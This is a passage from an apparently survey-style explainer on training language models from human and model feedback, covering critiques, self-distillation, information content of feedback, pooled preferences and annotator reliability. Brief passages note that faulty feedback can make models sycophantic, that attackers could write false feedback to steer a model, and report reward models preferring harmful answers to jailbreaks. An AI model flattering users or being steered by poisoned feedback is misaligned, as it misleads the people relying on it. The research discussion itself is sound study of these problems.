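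A further complication is that the model wrote *y*<sub>1</sub> with the critique in its context. The standard correction multiplies each update by the probability of *y*<sub>1</sub> without the critique, divided by its probability with the critique. This ratio is a product over all the tokens, so it can become extreme. On a set of competition problems, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities averaged 142, equivalent to a factor of more than 10<sup>61</sup>. The researchers left the correction out, which slightly biased the updates but made training more stable and improved the final results. Their method also beat imitating only the successful revisions, as ILF does, because imitation makes no use of wrong second attempts.

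The second way is to have the model predict the critique of its own answer, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. The argument for this starts from how little a model learns from rewards when it rarely succeeds. Let ε be its success rate, and let *Z* be the contribution of one attempt to the update in some direction. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, *Z* is zero for every failure, so

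$$\mathbb{E}[Z] = \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[Z \mid \text{success}], \qquad \mathbb{E}[Z^2] = \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[Z^2 \mid \text{success}]$$

The ratio of the signal, |𝔼[*Z*]|, to the typical size of *Z*, √𝔼[*Z*²], is then at most √ε. The number of attempts needed to estimate the direction grows with the inverse square of this ratio, so it is at least on the order of 1/ε. One of the puzzles had a starting success rate of 0.1%, so it would need on the order of a thousand attempts. A critique, in contrast, gives the model words to learn from after every failure.

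Predicting critiques may not work on its own. When Luo and colleagues trained their model only to write critiques, using brief comments from GPT-5-nano, its average mathematics score fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. They attribute the drop to the comments' lack of detail. Song and colleagues used critique prediction as an additional task with a modest weight.

They tested both methods on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Besides Knights and Knaves, the puzzles were Binary Matrix, in which the model must find the distance from each grid cell to the nearest zero, and Shortest Path, in which it must find a route around obstacles. The table shows the share of problems solved on the first attempt.

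| Test | Untrained | Reward only | Ordinary training on both attempts | Self-distillation | Critique prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| MATH500, first training set | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| MATH500, second training set | 0.376 | 0.558 | 0.578 | 0.598 | 0.636 |

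On two of the puzzles, the new methods more than doubled the success rate of reward-only training. On Binary Matrix, ordinary training on both attempts already achieved nearly all of the gain. The gains on MATH500 were much smaller, at 2 to 8 percentage points over reward-only training. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test resembled the training problems. A program generated all the puzzles in the same way, while the mathematics problems for training and testing came from different collections.

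The methods also helped with creative writing. On a story-writing test, a model judge scored reward-only training at 6.83 out of 10, self-distillation at 8.80 and critique prediction at 8.40. Once trained, a model that predicts critiques can also criticise and revise its own answers. This improved its results further, mostly in the first few rounds.

To check whether the content of the critiques mattered, the researchers replaced each one with only a statement that the previous answer was correct or incorrect. Self-distillation then did worse on both MATH500 and Knights and Knaves. The model still got a second attempt in this test, but without an explanation of its mistake, so the second attempt alone doesn't explain the gains.

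However, a model wrote all these critiques. It was a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, almost thirty times the size of the learner, and it was instructed to give concrete hints in under 200 words. Some of its critiques went beyond hints. In one Shortest Path example, the small model wrongly concluded that no route existed, and the critique listed every cell on a correct route. In a mathematics example, the critique gave the correct final sum.

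Part of the improvement may therefore come from copying a stronger model's answers. The baselines didn't include training the small model directly on the large model's solutions, which would have helped to separate the effect of copying from that of the feedback. The experiment shows that a good critic can teach a weak model a great deal through words, but not that people's comments, which are slower to collect and probably less thorough, would do the same.

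### Finding the error by rereading

Several projects from 2026 use a critique without having the model write a second attempt. The model computes token probabilities for its first attempt twice, once as the student, given only the question, and once as the teacher, given the critique as well. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at each token.

Suppose the student gives the token "14" in the Moon answer a probability of 0.6. The teacher, which also sees the comment "the cycle takes about 29.5 days", gives it 0.05. The difference in log probability is about −2.5, which pushes the student strongly away from "14". The teacher and student largely agree on sentence 1, which drew no criticism, so little changes there. The model thus converts the comment into something like a mark on a passage, which solves the credit assignment problem without annotators having to highlight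 anything.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) contrasts self-distillation with feedback-conditional policies, which treat a comment as a goal. When a response gets a negative comment, such a policy learns only to associate that kind of response with the comment. Self-distillation uses the comment to identify what was wrong with the response.

Some kinds of additional information help the teacher more than others. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared a step-by-step critique of the model's own reasoning with a reference solution to the same problem. The critique improved accuracy by 16.11 points more than GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward, and by 5.27 points more than the reference solution, which therefore beat GRPO by about 11 points. According to their analysis, the critique changed only the tokens where the reasoning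 went wrong.

*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) examines the same contrast more closely. Given a reference solution, the teacher reacted no differently at the model's errors than elsewhere in the text, but given a critique, it did react at the errors. It also gave more probability to words that begin a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", two to three times as often at the errors as usual. Access to a correct solution doesn't seem to be enough for the teacher to locate where a different attempt went wrong, whereas a critique states it.

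These critiques also came from models, but the critic need not be larger than the learner. In the same work, training on the model's own critiques kept most of the gain from the best critiques. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) had models criticise their own failed attempts at science questions. It trained the teacher to make better use of the critiques before the student learned from the teacher. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score to 78.14%, from 74.87% with ordinary self-distillation. Most of the gain came from physics, where the score rose by more than 7 points. In chemistry and materials science, it rose by about 1 point or less.

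### Comments applied too widely

A written comment can express a general preference without saying when it applies, whereas a comparison concerns only two particular responses. For example, a parent who tells a chatbot to explain things with household objects probably means when it answers a child's science questions. A model that generalizes too broadly from this comment may also use household objects to answer a question about tax.

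*Over-generalisation* of this kind is common. *RLVF* (2024) studied what happens when a developer trains a model to follow one short piece of feedback from a user. Existing training methods severely changed the model's behaviour even on prompts unrelated to the feedback. The paper proposed Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization (C3PO), which uses existing language models to create small training sets from the feedback. Some examples show the change the user wants, and others show behaviour on unrelated prompts that should stay the same. C3PO greatly reduced over-generalisation, and the model still followed the feedback where it was relevant.

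The solution relies on a language model to infer what the user meant. The model may apply a remark about household objects to all science or only to astronomy, and the remark itself may not show which the user intended. The work also leaves open how to incorporate the long series of comments that a real user would produce.

ILF offers some protection against applying feedback too broadly, because annotators comment on one response and the model imitates one revision for that prompt. If a developer collects many such revisions, the model can learn from them where a change belongs. However, in preliminary tests with several rounds of ILF, Chen and colleagues found that further training sometimes made the model forget older feedback.

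### Comments that are wrong

A mistaken verdict pushes training slightly in the wrong direction, and other verdicts may cancel it out, but a mistaken comment can introduce a specific falsehood. If an annotator believes the Moon's cycle takes 14 days and tells the model to correct an answer of 29.5, a model that follows instructions well will produce a fluent answer with the wrong number.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* warns that training models on comments may teach them to follow critiques indiscriminately. The survey cites evidence that even innocent mistakes in feedback can make models sycophantic, meaning they agree with the user at the expense of the truth. It adds that an attacker could write false feedback to control what a model does.

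The harm a wrong comment does depends on how the revision is checked. In the coding experiment, researchers removed incorrect comments by hand, and a revision had to pass the tests before the model was trained to imitate it. The summarisation experiment had a weaker safeguard. A model scored each revision on whether it incorporated the comment, so a revision that repeated an annotator's mistake would have scored well.

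When there is a known answer, the reward provides a similar check on self-distillation. If a bad critique leads to a wrong second attempt, that attempt gets no reward, and subtracting the baseline makes the model less likely to repeat it. Critique prediction has no such check, because the model learns to reproduce the critic's words whether or not they are true. Song and colleagues expect that comments from real users will need filtering, since they can be noisy or subjective.

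Feedback-conditional policies are also vulnerable to misplaced praise. Luo and colleagues require only that the feedback is not deceptive, not that it is detailed. But if reviewers often praise confident mistakes, the model will learn to associate those mistakes with praise, and asking it for a praiseworthy answer will produce more of them.

For essays, advice and most conversations, no test can show whether following a comment improved the answer, so a person or a model has to judge the revision. In the story-writing experiment, models supplied both the critiques and the reward. If the critic and the judge overlook the same fault, the training won't correct it.

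## What each kind of feedback reveals about quality

The case for each family of feedback depends on how much a developer can infer from it. Suppose one annotator compares two bad answers to the Moon question. The first attributes the phases to the Earth's shadow and the second to clouds, and the annotator picks the first because it at least involves the right objects. Another annotator compares two good answers, a corrected version of A (with 29.5 days and no repetition) and the one-sentence answer B, and picks the first because it is more complete. The developer receives the same record from both annotators, showing only that the first answer won.

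The record shows only which answer in each pair the annotator preferred. It doesn't show how strong the preference was, how good either answer is, where any fault lies, why the annotator chose that answer, or how to fix the other one. Scores of 2 and 1 for the bad pair and 5 and 4 for the good pair would show the difference in quality between the pairs, and the gap between two scores is a rough guide to the strength of the preference. Marks on passages show where the faults are, and a label such as "false" gives part of the reason for the choice. A written comment can cover all of this but seldom does. For example, "The Earth's shadow causes eclipses, not phases" explains what is wrong without saying what does cause the phases. A rewrite corrects the answer but doesn't explain why the change was needed.

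### Bits and useful content

Information theory offers a common unit for these differences. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The *entropy* *H* of an unknown quantity measures how uncertain it is, in bits, and the information that feedback *F* carries about quality *Q* is the uncertainty it removes:

$$I(Q;F) = H(Q) - H(Q \mid F)$$

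Feedback with *n* possible values can remove at most log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits.

| Feedback | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on a pair | 2 | 1 bit |
| Score out of five | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| Six-step preference, from "much better" to "much worse" | 6 | 2.6 bits |
| Each of four sentences marked sound or faulty | 16 | 4 bits |
| Which three sentences of forty are false | 9,880 | 13.3 bits |
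| Ranking of nine responses | 362,880 | 18.5 bits |

The 36 comparisons in a ranking of nine responses therefore carry at most 18.5 bits together, and not 36.

These figures are ceilings, and mistakes lower them. Suppose either answer is equally likely to be the better one, and annotators pick the worse one 27% of the time, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts when the rewards differ by 1. Each verdict then carries

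$$1 - H(0.27) = 1 + 0.27\log_2 0.27 + 0.73\log_2 0.73 \approx 0.16 \text{ bits}$$

Even six such verdicts together carry less information than one reliable verdict. Scores can also carry much less information than their scale allows. If annotators give half of all answers a 3 and the other half a 4, a score carries at most 1 bit, the same maximum as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

A comment can take so many possible values that the ceiling on its information means little. A string of random letters has more entropy than an English sentence of the same length, but it contains no information about the answer. A comment's useful content depends on how many possibilities it rules out, which has little to do with its length. For example, "29.5 days, not 14" helps a model correct response A more than a paragraph about the answer's friendly tone would.

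Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) build a theory on this idea in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*. In one of their examples, a learner guesses how a biased coin will land and receives one bit of feedback, "match" or "miss". If the learner is also told that the coin seems to favour tails, it can rule out many more hypotheses about the coin. If the feedback is random text, the learner can never rule out any hypotheses.

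They then consider a solution with *L* steps, each chosen from *S* possibilities, which earns a reward only if every step is right. The problem works like a combination lock, so the table gives figures for a lock with four dials of ten digits each.

| Feedback on each attempt | How the difficulty grows | Lock with four dials |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the lock opens | *S*<sup>*L*</sup> | 10,000 |
| Which dial is the first wrong one | *S* × *L* | 40 |
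| The right digit for the first wrong dial | *L* | 4 |
| The whole combination | Constant | 1 |

The measure of difficulty is roughly the length of the longest series of attempts in which each one could still teach the learner something new. It ignores constant factors, so the right-hand column is only illustrative, but the gap between the first two rows is exponential and comes entirely from knowing where the first mistake is.

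The example is the worst case for verdicts, because an attempt with three right digits gets the same verdict as one with none. Someone who could ask which of two wrong combinations was closer could work out the dials one at a time. Jia and colleagues' proof that learning from outcomes is nearly as easy as learning from steps is also consistent with the table, because it assumes data that already cover the relevant situations, whereas a person trying a lock has to find the right combination first. Xu and colleagues also assume that the learner can interpret the feedback and that it is correct on average.

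### Feedback as a choice among options

How much an annotator's choice reveals also depends on what else the annotator could have chosen. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use this idea to describe many kinds of feedback with one formula. They wrote about robots, but the formula carries over to text. It treats each piece of feedback *c* as a choice from a set of options *C*, and uses a *grounding* function ψ to translate each option into behaviour that has a reward:

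$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\alpha\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\alpha\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

The number α measures how reliably the person chooses the option with the highest reward. (Jeon and colleagues call it β, but the earlier formulas use β for the strength of the KL penalty.) When the options are two responses, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

In other kinds of feedback, the options are implicit. Someone who writes a model answer has chosen it from everything they could have written. A thumbs-down can be read as a similar implicit choice. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations, so they treat a punishment as a preference for the behaviour the person expected. If users judge chatbots the same way, a thumbs-up doesn't establish an absolute level of quality, because the same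 answer might please a user who expected little and disappoint one who expected more. Jeon and colleagues also imagine asking people to pick the best segment of a robot's path, which resembles highlighting the best passage of a response.

A comment corresponds to all the responses that are consistent with it. Read literally, "get the number of days right" is consistent with the bare answer "29.5 days". But an annotator who wanted such a short answer would probably have asked for one. The formula accounts for this because it compares the comment with others the annotator could have made.

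Suppose a developer thinks an annotator is equally likely to care mainly about accuracy or brevity, and lets the annotator make one change to response A, either correcting the 14 days or deleting the repetition. Assume that α is 1, that an annotator who cares about accuracy values the correction 3 points more than the deletion, and that one who cares about brevity values the deletion 3 points more. An annotator who cares about accuracy would then choose the correction 95% of the time, and one who cares about brevity would choose it 5% of the time. If the annotator makes the correction, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the annotator cares mainly about accuracy.

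A comparison between A and B would reveal much less, because B is more accurate and shorter, so either kind of annotator would probably choose it. But a comparison between the corrected A and a short, false answer could reveal as much as the edit did. Much of the difference in information therefore comes from the answers being compared rather than the kind of feedback.

The same reasoning can go wrong if the developer is mistaken about the options the annotator considered. An annotator who corrects the number but leaves the repetition may not have noticed it, in which case the developer would be wrong to conclude that they didn't mind it. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) lists other things that affect feedback, including what the person knows and how tired they are. The formula reduces all of this to one number, α. Metz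 and colleagues nevertheless consider pairwise comparisons a very limited way to give feedback and want developers to support more kinds.

Jeon and colleagues' formula also lets a developer combine several kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, and choose the kind that should reduce uncertainty most. In their experiments, demonstrations were the best choice early, when the learner knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better later for refining it. The type of feedback a person chooses can also be informative. For example, someone who switches a robot off when they could have corrected it probably thinks the problem is serious.

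### When comparisons reveal more than corrections

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (July 2026) prove that unlimited comparisons leave fewer possible reward functions than unlimited corrections, demonstrations or emergency stops. This seems to favour comparisons, but they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the teacher never makes a mistake.

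Under these assumptions, each piece of feedback rules out some of the possible weights. Suppose the features of a Moon answer are the number of false statements and the number of sentences. If a teacher prefers a true four-sentence answer to a false one-sentence answer, then a false statement must be at least as bad as three extra sentences, which rules out every weighting that values accuracy less. The size of the remaining set measures how much the developer still doesn't know about the weights.

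Comparisons have an advantage in the proof because they may involve any two paths, including paths with different starting points, whereas a correction compares a robot's path with a better one from the same starting point. In language-model training, the prompt corresponds to the starting point, and annotators normally compare two responses to the same prompt. Under Larian and colleagues' definitions, unlimited comparisons of this kind would leave the same set of possible rewards as unlimited corrections.

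The order also changes when feedback is scarce. With five pieces of feedback of each kind, demonstrations narrowed down the possible rewards the most, because each one implies that the demonstrated path is better than many alternatives. Comparisons came next, followed by corrections and emergency stops.

In simulated worlds containing lava, the learner inferred a better reward function from randomly sampled emergency stops than from randomly sampled comparisons. The stops were concentrated at points where the robot was about to enter the lava, the most important thing to avoid, while two randomly chosen paths rarely differed in whether they touched it. Comparisons between random pairs of language model responses may have the same weakness when a serious fault is rare.

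Larian and colleagues also prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can fail to determine rewards that matter in another. This limit applies to every kind of feedback they studied. A chatbot developer would face a similar limit if the prompts never tested some quality. For example, annotators who judge only astronomy answers give the developer little evidence about how much they mind badly organised code.

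### How much comments add in HelpSteer3

*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* measures the information in real annotations from the HelpSteer3 data, in which several people compared the same two responses, stated how strongly they preferred one, and wrote comments. It trains a simple statistical model, logistic regression, to predict which response the majority of annotators preferred. It estimates the information in each kind of feedback from how much that feedback improves predictions on unseen data.

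An annotator's binary preference carried most of the information about the majority preference. The stated strength of that preference and the written reasons for it added only a little. According to the survey, binary feedback is therefore often efficient for general alignment, but the result depends on the target, and goals such as finding the faulty step in a solution require richer feedback.

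The analysis builds its target, the majority preference, from the same binary verdicts it evaluates, which gives binary preferences a large advantage. If three annotators decided by tossing coins, each verdict would still match the majority 75% of the time, because it would differ only when the other two annotators both chose the other option. Each verdict would therefore provide 1 − *H*(0.25), or 0.19 bits, of information about the majority preference and none about quality.

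The way Nvidia prepared the data increases the overlap. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports that three to five people judged each pair. The researchers kept the three judgments that agreed most and discarded pairs on which even those three differed widely. This makes the majority preference more reliable but leaves less for any other feedback to explain. If a single verdict matched the majority 95% of the time, only about 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the majority preference would remain, and no comment could add more information about it than that. A fairer test would use one annotator's feedback to predict other annotators' verdicts, or to identify faults that experts had confirmed independently.

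The analysis also puts the comments at a disadvantage by reducing each text to an embedding, a list of 384 numbers produced by a small language model. An embedding captures the topic and tone of a text well but can lose details. "29.5 days, not 14" and "14 days, not 29.5" probably have very similar embeddings, although only one is right. The estimate for written feedback is therefore closer to a minimum than to a measure of what a capable reader could learn from it.

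Comments were much better at predicting how strongly an annotator preferred the chosen response. They provided 0.89 bits of information about strength beyond the binary preference, out of a possible 1.58 bits for three degrees of strength. Shuffling the comments among annotators reduced this figure to about zero.

However, the annotators wrote these explanations, of 10 to 50 words, to justify the preference they had just given. Some of the information may come from phrases such as "slightly better" that only restate that preference. Some may also come from clues to the type of task, because the figure for all tasks together is higher than for any of the four types alone (0.72 to 0.86 bits). Annotators of the multilingual tasks, who worked for a different company, tended to give milder preferences, so recognising a multilingual task would help to predict the strength of the preference.

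The survey also reports that, in embedding space, comments point from the rejected response towards the preferred one. To test this, it subtracts the embedding of one response from that of the other, does the same for the comments on them, and measures how closely the two differences align. The average cosine similarity was 0.07, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. This is small, but clearly higher than the zero found after shuffling.

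This test can't support the conclusion, because the annotators' preferences have no effect on its result. When an annotator prefers the second response, the analysis reverses both differences, which leaves their product unchanged: (−*a*) · (−*b*) = *a* · *b*. The similarity would still be 0.07 if every annotator had preferred the other response. The similarity shows only that comments resemble the responses they discuss, as one would expect if a comment on an answer about the Moon mentions the Moon.

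A third claim, that comments help explain why annotators disagree, has a similar problem. The survey predicted disagreement from the response texts alone, leaving out the comments to avoid circular reasoning. The responses explained about 10% of the variation in disagreement, but this doesn't show whether comments help explain it. Of the three claims about comments, the one about strength has the best evidence.

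### Order and strength

The strength of a preference matters when training can't improve every answer at once. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, distinguish *ordinal* feedback, which only ranks answers, from *cardinal* feedback, which also shows how much better one answer is than another. In their example, model A avoids a dangerous error in a medical answer, while model B has better spelling and style on two other prompts. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but model A is far better if the medical correction is worth 100 points and each improvement in style is worth 0.2.

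Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method using only ordinal feedback can always find the best model among those a developer could build. This problem doesn't arise if one of those models gives the best answer to every prompt, but in practice the limits of the model and the KL penalty force compromises between prompts. When they followed 100 test examples during DPO training, the average loss fell, but 27% had a higher loss than before training.

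The Bradley–Terry model estimates how strongly people prefer one response to another from how often they choose it. This works only if people make more mistakes when the difference matters less. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling error to the same answer with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model assigns both improvements the same large gap in reward.

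An ordinary rating scale doesn't fully solve this problem, since a 5 isn't necessarily five times as good as a 1. Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people how much they would pay to replace one response with a better one. Five annotators gave more than 25,000 judgments and reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than only choosing the better response. In one pair with a high value (6.34), the worse response to a question about data structures was just a spreadsheet error message. In another with a low value (0.13), both responses explained "nuclear family" correctly, but one was more formal and informative.

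A model trained on these amounts predicted the amounts for new pairs with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on the choices. The first model had the advantage of training on the same kind of data it had to predict, but the result still shows that the stated amounts are consistent enough to learn from and that binary choices are a poor substitute for them.

But nobody paid these amounts, and people's ideas of a reasonable price differ. Whitfill and Slocum therefore propose dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation. This puts everyone on a common scale but also removes any real difference in how much people care. They can accept this because they want to satisfy a single preference, the developer's, but it becomes a problem when a developer wants to satisfy many users with different needs.

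### When people want different things

Pooled comparisons can mislead, as *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows with the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to university. Suppose the developer asks users whether an answer should mention the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. If 80% of the users come from high-income families and prefer answers without the information, answers that include it lose 80% of the comparisons. But the information may benefit each low-income student by 10 points and inconvenience each of the others by only 1 point. The average benefit is then 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, so including the information would be better for users overall.

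The students' income is what Siththaranjan and colleagues call *hidden context*, information that affects the feedback but isn't available to the reward model. They prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that a response wins against the others. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that annotators are equally likely to see any pair.

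*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the winner under this rule can lose to another option in a direct contest. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three Moon answers in the order B, C, D, and the other 40% rank them C, D, B. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| Answer | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
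| C | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| D | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B beats both of the others, but the reward model ranks C highest. That may be a reasonable compromise, because nobody ranks C last. However, this ranking results from how the training procedure combines the verdicts, and the developer may never have considered whether that was the right rule.

Pooling people's judgments is harmless when they differ only by random noise of the same kind for every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model then ranks responses by their average value to users, but that in general even unlimited comparisons can't identify this average. The noise assumption is plausible when people judge whether the Moon's cycle takes 14 or 29.5 days, but less plausible when they decide how much detail to include.

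Hidden context can also come from the developer's own instructions. Anthropic published a dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful response in one part and the less harmful response in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, without labels showing which question the annotators had answered. They then tested the models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

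| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picks the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

As a solution, the researchers propose a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each response. A harmful but helpful answer gets a wide range, because some of the verdicts favour such answers and others don't. When the researchers judged each response by the low end of its range, one version of the model preferred the harmful answer for only 13.4% of the jailbreaks. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, nearly as good as that of the ordinary model trained on both parts. The method found signs of the conflict in binary feedback alone, although it couldn't identify what the conflict was about.

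Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much pooling can reduce the value users get. They define *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the average value users get from the best possible policy to the average value they get from the policy a method produces. They assume that each user assigns every response a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses according to the Bradley–Terry model, with reliability α.

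Their proof uses a small group of users with a strong preference. Suppose α is 5, and 20% of users value a special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special response at 0 and all the others at 0.1. When the special response competes with any other, the small group chooses it 99.3% of the time and the large group 37.8% of the time. Overall it wins

$$0.2 \times 0.993 + 0.8 \times 0.378 \approx 0.50$$

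The other responses also split their contests evenly, so every comparison is a tie. If each user gives a single verdict, no amount of data will identify the special response. Yet its average value is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. A developer who can only guess among many responses will therefore usually get about 40% of the possible value.

In general, no method that uses one comparison per user can guarantee a distortion below

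$$\frac{\alpha}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\alpha}}{1 - e^{-\alpha}}$$

This is 2.53 when α is 5, and it grows roughly in proportion to α, so more reliable users can make the worst case worse. A user who always picks the response they value more, however small the difference, reveals nothing about how strongly they prefer it.

RLHF and DPO can do considerably worse than this limit, especially when the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the original model. If no set of rewards fits all the verdicts, the reward model fits the most common comparisons best, but the policy may have to choose between responses that annotators rarely compared with each other. *Nash learning from human feedback* reaches the limit by looking for a policy that no other allowed policy would beat on average in direct comparisons.

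More detailed feedback could distinguish the groups in these examples. If everyone used the same scale honestly, their average scores would show that the special response is worth more. A comment such as "I can't afford university without a grant" gives the reason for a preference and shows which kind of user has it. But scores give the most influence to people with extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, and users who know about it have a reason to exaggerate.

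A developer can also keep binary feedback and record who gave it. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) use one comparison from each user to train a policy that may respond differently to different groups. They tested it on comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees. For the group that fared worst, the distortion was 1.08 (1 is ideal), compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without groups. A group's distortion can approach 1 if its members share a favourite, but the worst case is no better than without groups if the groups are unrelated to what people value.

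## How consistently people give each kind, and at what cost

A label is useful for training only if it reflects a stable judgment. If an annotator who preferred the one-sentence Moon answer this morning would have picked the four-sentence one this afternoon, a developer learns nothing about either answer from that choice. Researchers can check for consistency by having several people judge the same response or one person judge it twice.

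Raw percentages of agreement can mislead, because some matches happen by chance. Suppose two annotators each call 90% of sentences true but choose the sentences at random. They will still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement *p*<sub>o</sub> with the agreement *p*<sub>e</sub> that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

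Kappa is 0 for these two annotators and would be 1 if they always agreed. *Krippendorff's alpha* uses a similar correction and can handle rating scales and more than two annotators.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same texts

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found people more consistent at comparing than at scoring. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) tested this directly in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. Sixteen university students used a five-point scale to rate 800 English translations of German sentences from TED talks, and 14 students compared the same translations in 400 pairs. A quarter of the items appeared twice, to test whether each student would give the same answer again. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha.

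| | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Between students | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between students, after adjusting each one's scale | 0.28 | – |
| Same student, second time | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Between the most self-consistent students | 0.51 (8 students, adjusted) | 0.39 (5 students) |
| Between students, without the most disputed translations | 0.32 (adjusted) | 0.35 |

Neither format was clearly more reliable. Students were more consistent with themselves when they compared than when they rated, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance. Researchers can correct ratings for strict and lenient markers by subtracting each person's average score and dividing by the spread of their scores, while comparisons have no equivalent correction. The higher figures in the fourth row depend on very few people, whom Kreutzer and colleagues selected after seeing the data.

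The students found comparing translations slightly easier than rating them (5.7 versus 4.8 on a scale where 10 meant very easy). Raters had trouble weighing different kinds of error against each other, while students making comparisons had trouble when the translations were similar or similarly bad. Comparisons may therefore become harder as a model improves and its responses to a prompt become more alike.

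Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, ran a similar test on a chatbot's responses. One group of crowdworkers rated 1,000 responses on a scale of 1 to 7, and another group compared the same responses in 500 pairs, with ties allowed. Four people judged each response or pair, and the researchers combined three of the four labels. They then converted the ratings into preferences by treating the higher-rated response in each pair as the preferred one.

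The two formats gave different results for 59.4% of the pairs, and most of these mismatches involve a tie. (The paper's introduction gives 58% for people, but its results table shows that 58% is the figure for GPT-3.5, which did the same task.)

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% |
| Tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% |
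| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

When both formats produced a winner, the winner was the same about two-thirds of the time. Ties were more common with ratings because about 80% of responses scored above 4, which left little room to separate them.

The headline figure also includes ordinary disagreement between people, since different crowdworkers used the two formats. Bansal and colleagues measured this disagreement by comparing a fourth person's choice with the majority of the other three, and found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only one side had called a tie. Scored the same way, the ratings and comparisons in the table above agree 63.1% of the time (40.6% plus half of 45.0%). Changing the format therefore altered the results about as much as replacing a three-person majority with one more person. The format probably has some effect of its own, because two three-person results should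 match more closely than a majority and a single vote.

Some annotators' explanations suggest that seeing an alternative may change what people look for in a response. In one example, annotators who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated them separately penalised the denser one for not following the instructions.

The format can also affect which model seems better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses to 553 new prompts. People then judged these picks, along with randomly chosen responses, against responses from an older OpenAI model. When people compared responses, the random choices won 33.9% of the time, the ratings model's picks 39.2% and the comparisons model's picks 45.1%. When people rated them instead, the ratings model's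 picks beat random choice by 5.0 points and the comparisons model's by 4.3. The researchers conclude that each test favours the reward model trained on the same format. The ratings model's lead of 0.7 points is too small to show this for ratings, but the comparisons model's clear advantage did disappear when people rated.

### Confident wording hides errors

Annotators can agree and still be wrong. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers check responses for ten types of error and had a separate group give overall scores. On another chance-corrected scale, agreement ranged from 0.94 for refusals, which are easy to spot, to 0.64 for factual errors, which take effort to check.

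The overall scores showed the same difference. Refusals lowered them the most, while factual errors and misstatements of information in the prompt lowered them much less. A false answer can therefore still get a good overall score, which is a reason to ask about facts separately.

But asking separate questions did not produce fully separate judgments. Hosking and colleagues included some responses that a model had written for a different prompt. These were off topic but no less true than the others, and annotators were told to judge facts regardless of the prompt. They still marked these responses as less factual. A poor impression of the whole response seems to have affected their other answers, which psychologists call a halo effect. The same may also have happened in HelpSteer.

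In a second experiment, the researchers instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously. They carefully checked 300 responses themselves for each type of error and compared their findings with the crowdworkers' marks. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but missed more in assertive responses and fewer in cautious ones. They also marked more factual errors in cautious responses than in normal ones, while the researchers found fewer.

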